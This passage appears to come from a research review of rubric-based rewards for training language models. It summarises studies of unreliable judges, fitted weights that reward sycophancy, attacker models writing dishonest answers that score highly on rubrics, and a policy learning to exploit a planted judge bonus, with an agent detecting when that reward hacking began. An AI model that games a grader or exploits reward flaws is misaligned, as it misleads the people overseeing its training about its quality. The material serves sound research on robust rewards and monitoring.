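Bagaria and colleagues therefore also changed the answers. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7 per cent of cases. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44 per cent and reversed the intended verdicts in 18 per cent.

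They then kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8 per cent of cases for one model's answers and 32.2 per cent for another's. This result is harder to interpret because an answer can fail both versions. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose fails whether the criterion requires the correct dose or an incorrect one. In most of the unchanged cases, the judge failed the answer both times.

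The judge and the model that wrote the contrasting answers each had only 7 billion parameters, so stronger models would probably do better. The contrasting answers are easy to produce, and a developer could use them to test a judge before relying on it in a consistency filter. This would test only the judge, not whether the criterion is a good one.

### Deciding in advance which way a criterion counts

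Fitting weights to labels can also reward a fault. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) converted Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored behaviours. They fitted weights to 89 of them so that the weighted total would reproduce a model's own rankings of answers. With rankings from Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for a second model and negative for a third.

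Sign constraints prevent the fitted weights from rewarding undesirable behaviour or penalising desirable behaviour. Before fitting the weights, the developer uses the constitution to mark each behaviour as desirable or undesirable. The labels can then determine how much a behaviour counts, but not whether it earns or loses points.

To test a correction, Gaebler and colleagues increased the penalty on sycophancy and trained the three models on the answers that scored highest. Afterwards, the models' ratings of a piece of work depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The training data contained only poems and mathematical solutions, but the models also improved on arguments. The sign-constrained reward gave similar results.

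Sign constraints take little computation, but someone has to choose a direction for every criterion. That is difficult for concision, which improves some answers and harms others. The labels still determine the size of each weight. A weight of zero would leave sycophancy unpenalized, and the weight on a permitted behaviour such as warmth could still reflect some of the same bias. The experiment also put limited pressure on the reward because it selected answers from fixed sets, so the policy could not search for new ways to exploit the reward.

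### Editing an answer to see what else improves

For training, it matters whether satisfying a criterion makes an answer better. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) test this in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. A model edits an answer as little as possible so that it meets every criterion in a generated rubric. A judge then scores the original and edited versions against an expert's rubric. If the generated criteria capture what the expert cares about, the edited version should score higher.

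For a single answer, the measure of improvement is:

$$Q^{+}=\frac{E_{\text{after}}-E_{\text{before}}}{n-E_{\text{before}}}$$

Here n is the number of criteria in the expert rubric, and E is the number the answer meets. Q⁺ is therefore the edit's net gain in expert criteria met, divided by the number the answer originally missed. A matching measure for harmful edits divides the net loss by the number the answer originally met.

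Suppose an expert rubric for the rice question requires a safe time limit, advice on reheating and a warning about rice left out all night. Answer A meets only the first. If the generated rubric requires headings and advice on reheating, the edited answer will include both, but only the advice on reheating counts towards the expert rubric. The edited answer now meets two of the three expert criteria, so Q⁺ is (2 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 0.5.

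Skalnes and colleagues tested rubrics from three models on 105 HealthBench questions, using answers from GPT-5.6-Terra. They also ran the test in reverse, editing answers to suit the expert rubric and scoring them with the model-generated one.

| How the model edited the answer | Result on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| To fail the generated rubric | Lost 55–70% of the expert criteria it had met |
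| To fail the expert rubric | Lost 40–65% of the generated criteria it had met |
| To pass the generated rubric | Gained 11% of missed expert criteria with Opus-5's rubrics; no significant gain with the other two |
| To pass the expert rubric | Significant gain only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |

Edits that made an answer worse on one rubric also tended to make it worse on the other, but edits that improved it on one rubric barely improved it on the other. Editing for one criterion at a time gave a similar result. At least one expert criterion improved in only 13 to 18 per cent of cases when the model edited an answer to meet a generated criterion it had failed, while at least one got worse in 43 to 53 per cent of cases when the model made an answer fail a generated criterion it had passed.

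One likely reason is that generated and expert rubrics tend to agree on the obvious requirements, which a strong model's answers already meet. The remaining criteria vary more from rubric to rubric. Making an answer fail every criterion at once may also require damaging it so badly that almost any rubric would detect the damage. Skalnes and colleagues found the same asymmetry in answers from most of the other models they tested, but not in those from Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

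This is discouraging for using the generated rubrics as rewards, because training depends on rewarding improvement. The rubrics look more useful for detecting when a model has got worse. Familiar measures such as similarity of wording and correlation between scores put all three generators in the middle of the range and did not reveal this asymmetry. But the test treats the expert rubric as complete, so a real improvement that the experts did not list gets no credit.

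All the generated rubrics were prompt-only. The test has not yet been run on pair-conditioned rubrics, though it would suit them well. If a writer explains why A beat B with the criterion "is concise", a model could shorten B but leave in its advice about the counter. The expert score would not rise, which would suggest that B's length was not the main problem.

### Putting candidate criteria on trial

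Expert rubrics are expensive. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, do without them by having a model compare the edited answers directly. To decide whether a candidate criterion belongs in a rubric, the system creates two pairs of answers:

1. A model writes an answer that meets the candidate criterion and the rest of the rubric, then edits it to violate only the candidate.
2. The model writes the best answer it can that violates the candidate but meets the rest of the rubric, then edits it to meet the candidate as well.

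The system accepts the criterion only if, in both pairs, the comparing model prefers the version that satisfies it. The second pair catches unnecessary requirements. Suppose the prompt asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the candidate criterion requires at least two steps of reasoning. Removing both steps from a good answer leaves only "29", which is worse, so the first pair supports the criterion. But a model trying to write a good one-step answer can point out that 29 is the only one of the three not divisible by 3. Splitting this into two steps doesn't improve it, so the system rejects the criterion.

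"Is concise" could fail in the same way. The best long answer to the rice question would resemble D, and shortening it might remove the advice on reheating.

Comparing answers written to satisfy the criteria works much better than judging whether the criteria sound sensible. In one experiment, a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics, and another model had to identify the better version. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 40 per cent of the time when it compared the rubrics' text and 91 per cent when it compared answers written to satisfy them. When it compared the text, it therefore chose the rubric with the harmful criterion more often than not.

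The full method averaged 79.2 per cent preference accuracy across nine test sets, compared with 76.0 for the best rival and 71.1 for rubrics written in one step. Without the second pair of answers, it scored 76.1. The paper also proves that comparing answers in this way can rank rubrics in the same order as full training would. But the proof assumes that training produces a policy that meets every criterion, and Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy fell far short of that.

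The method requires several new answers for each candidate, over as many as ten rounds per prompt, and it relies on a model to compare answers that may share the policy's mistakes. The experiments started from prompts alone, but a developer could test criteria drawn from a labelled pair the same way, because new answers decide the result.

### Repairing a rubric against a bad answer

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a rubric by searching for bad answers that score well. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault, and a separate model call confirms the fault. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if it lowers the bad answer's score and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds before training begins.

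The repaired rubrics averaged 77.1 per cent preference accuracy on the same nine test sets, compared with 74.0 for the best rival and 70.1 for the unrepaired rubrics. A different model wrote these rubrics, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in the previous experiment. Accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin.

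Repairing a rubric against a known bad answer is also accommodation. Suppose the attacker writes rice answer C, the single line that recommends leaving the rice on the counter overnight. The repair model could add "avoids recommending the counter overnight" or "contains more than one sentence". Either addition lowers C's score, but the second would also penalise any safe answer that fits in one sentence. The reviewer should reject the second, though the reliable way to tell the two apart is to score answers that were not used in the repair. Later rounds provide some fresh cases, but the same underlying model writes the attacks, confirms the faults and repairs the rubric, so faults it misses may survive every round. The nine test sets are better evidence because the system did not use them for repairs.

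*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) provides another source of fresh cases. Each task asks for a conclusion that the supplied evidence cannot support, and comes with a list of claims an honest answer may and may not make. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the evidence includes no trials of prevention. A model-written rubric gave credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. An attacking model gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that no probability could be calculated scored 36.

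The attacker's dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8 to 26 per cent of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models had written the rubric. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the attacker never succeeded against rubrics based on the lists of permitted claims. So a good rubric can withstand these attacks, at least when its writer knows what an honest answer looks like.

Measuring the failure rate is harder, because the result depends on which verifier decides whether an answer is dishonest. For one model's 45 rubrics, the measured rate was 33, 76 or 67 per cent depending on the verifier, even though the attacks and scores were the same. Anyone using fresh attacks to approve a repair would need to check the verifier too. These rubrics were also written without seeing any answers, and impossible tasks are not typical of what users request.

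### Watching a training run

Even a rubric that passes every check beforehand can fail once a policy trains on it. *Rubric Dropout* monitors training with a second, stronger judge. Every 20 steps, both judges score the policy's answers to prompts outside the training data. The criteria for these prompts are also separate from the training criteria, so this is the closest match to the frozen-criteria check.

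In a medical run, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall. The training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. A training judge that was always too generous by the same amount could not produce this pattern, because its score would rise and fall with the stronger judge's. The gap could still mislead if the stronger judge's errors changed as the policy's style changed.

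The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much to run, so it scored answers only occasionally. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step, which requires no extra calls to a judge. Late in training, dropping about half the criteria raised the score the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter policy by 2.0 points on medicine and 7.0 on science. Peak scores hardly changed, so the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Nearly all the comparisons rest on single runs.

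Leaving out criteria at random works less well when a rubric repeats itself. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an even chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and keeping or dropping each group as a whole raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

By contrast, giving more weight to criteria on which the policy's answers differed did 1.2 points worse in one medical run than leaving the rubric unchanged. The difference is small, but it is a reason for caution about selecting criteria mainly because they separate the current answers.

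A developer may also want to know when a policy began to exploit the reward. Nobody knows the true starting point in ordinary training, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known weakness by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

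They then built a detection agent that could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. By comparing answers from different stages of training, it detected the exploitation in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The agent doesn't repair the reward. They also can't measure its false-alarm rate, because the policy exploited the bonus in all six runs.

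The policy also learned to exploit a planted feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. The feature it exploited at step 68 was about equally common in good and bad answers early in training, while the one it exploited at step 478 was much rarer in good ones. This pattern is tentative because there were only six runs. But a writer that fits criteria to what the winning answers share will tend to pick features that accompany quality, which a policy may learn to exploit first.
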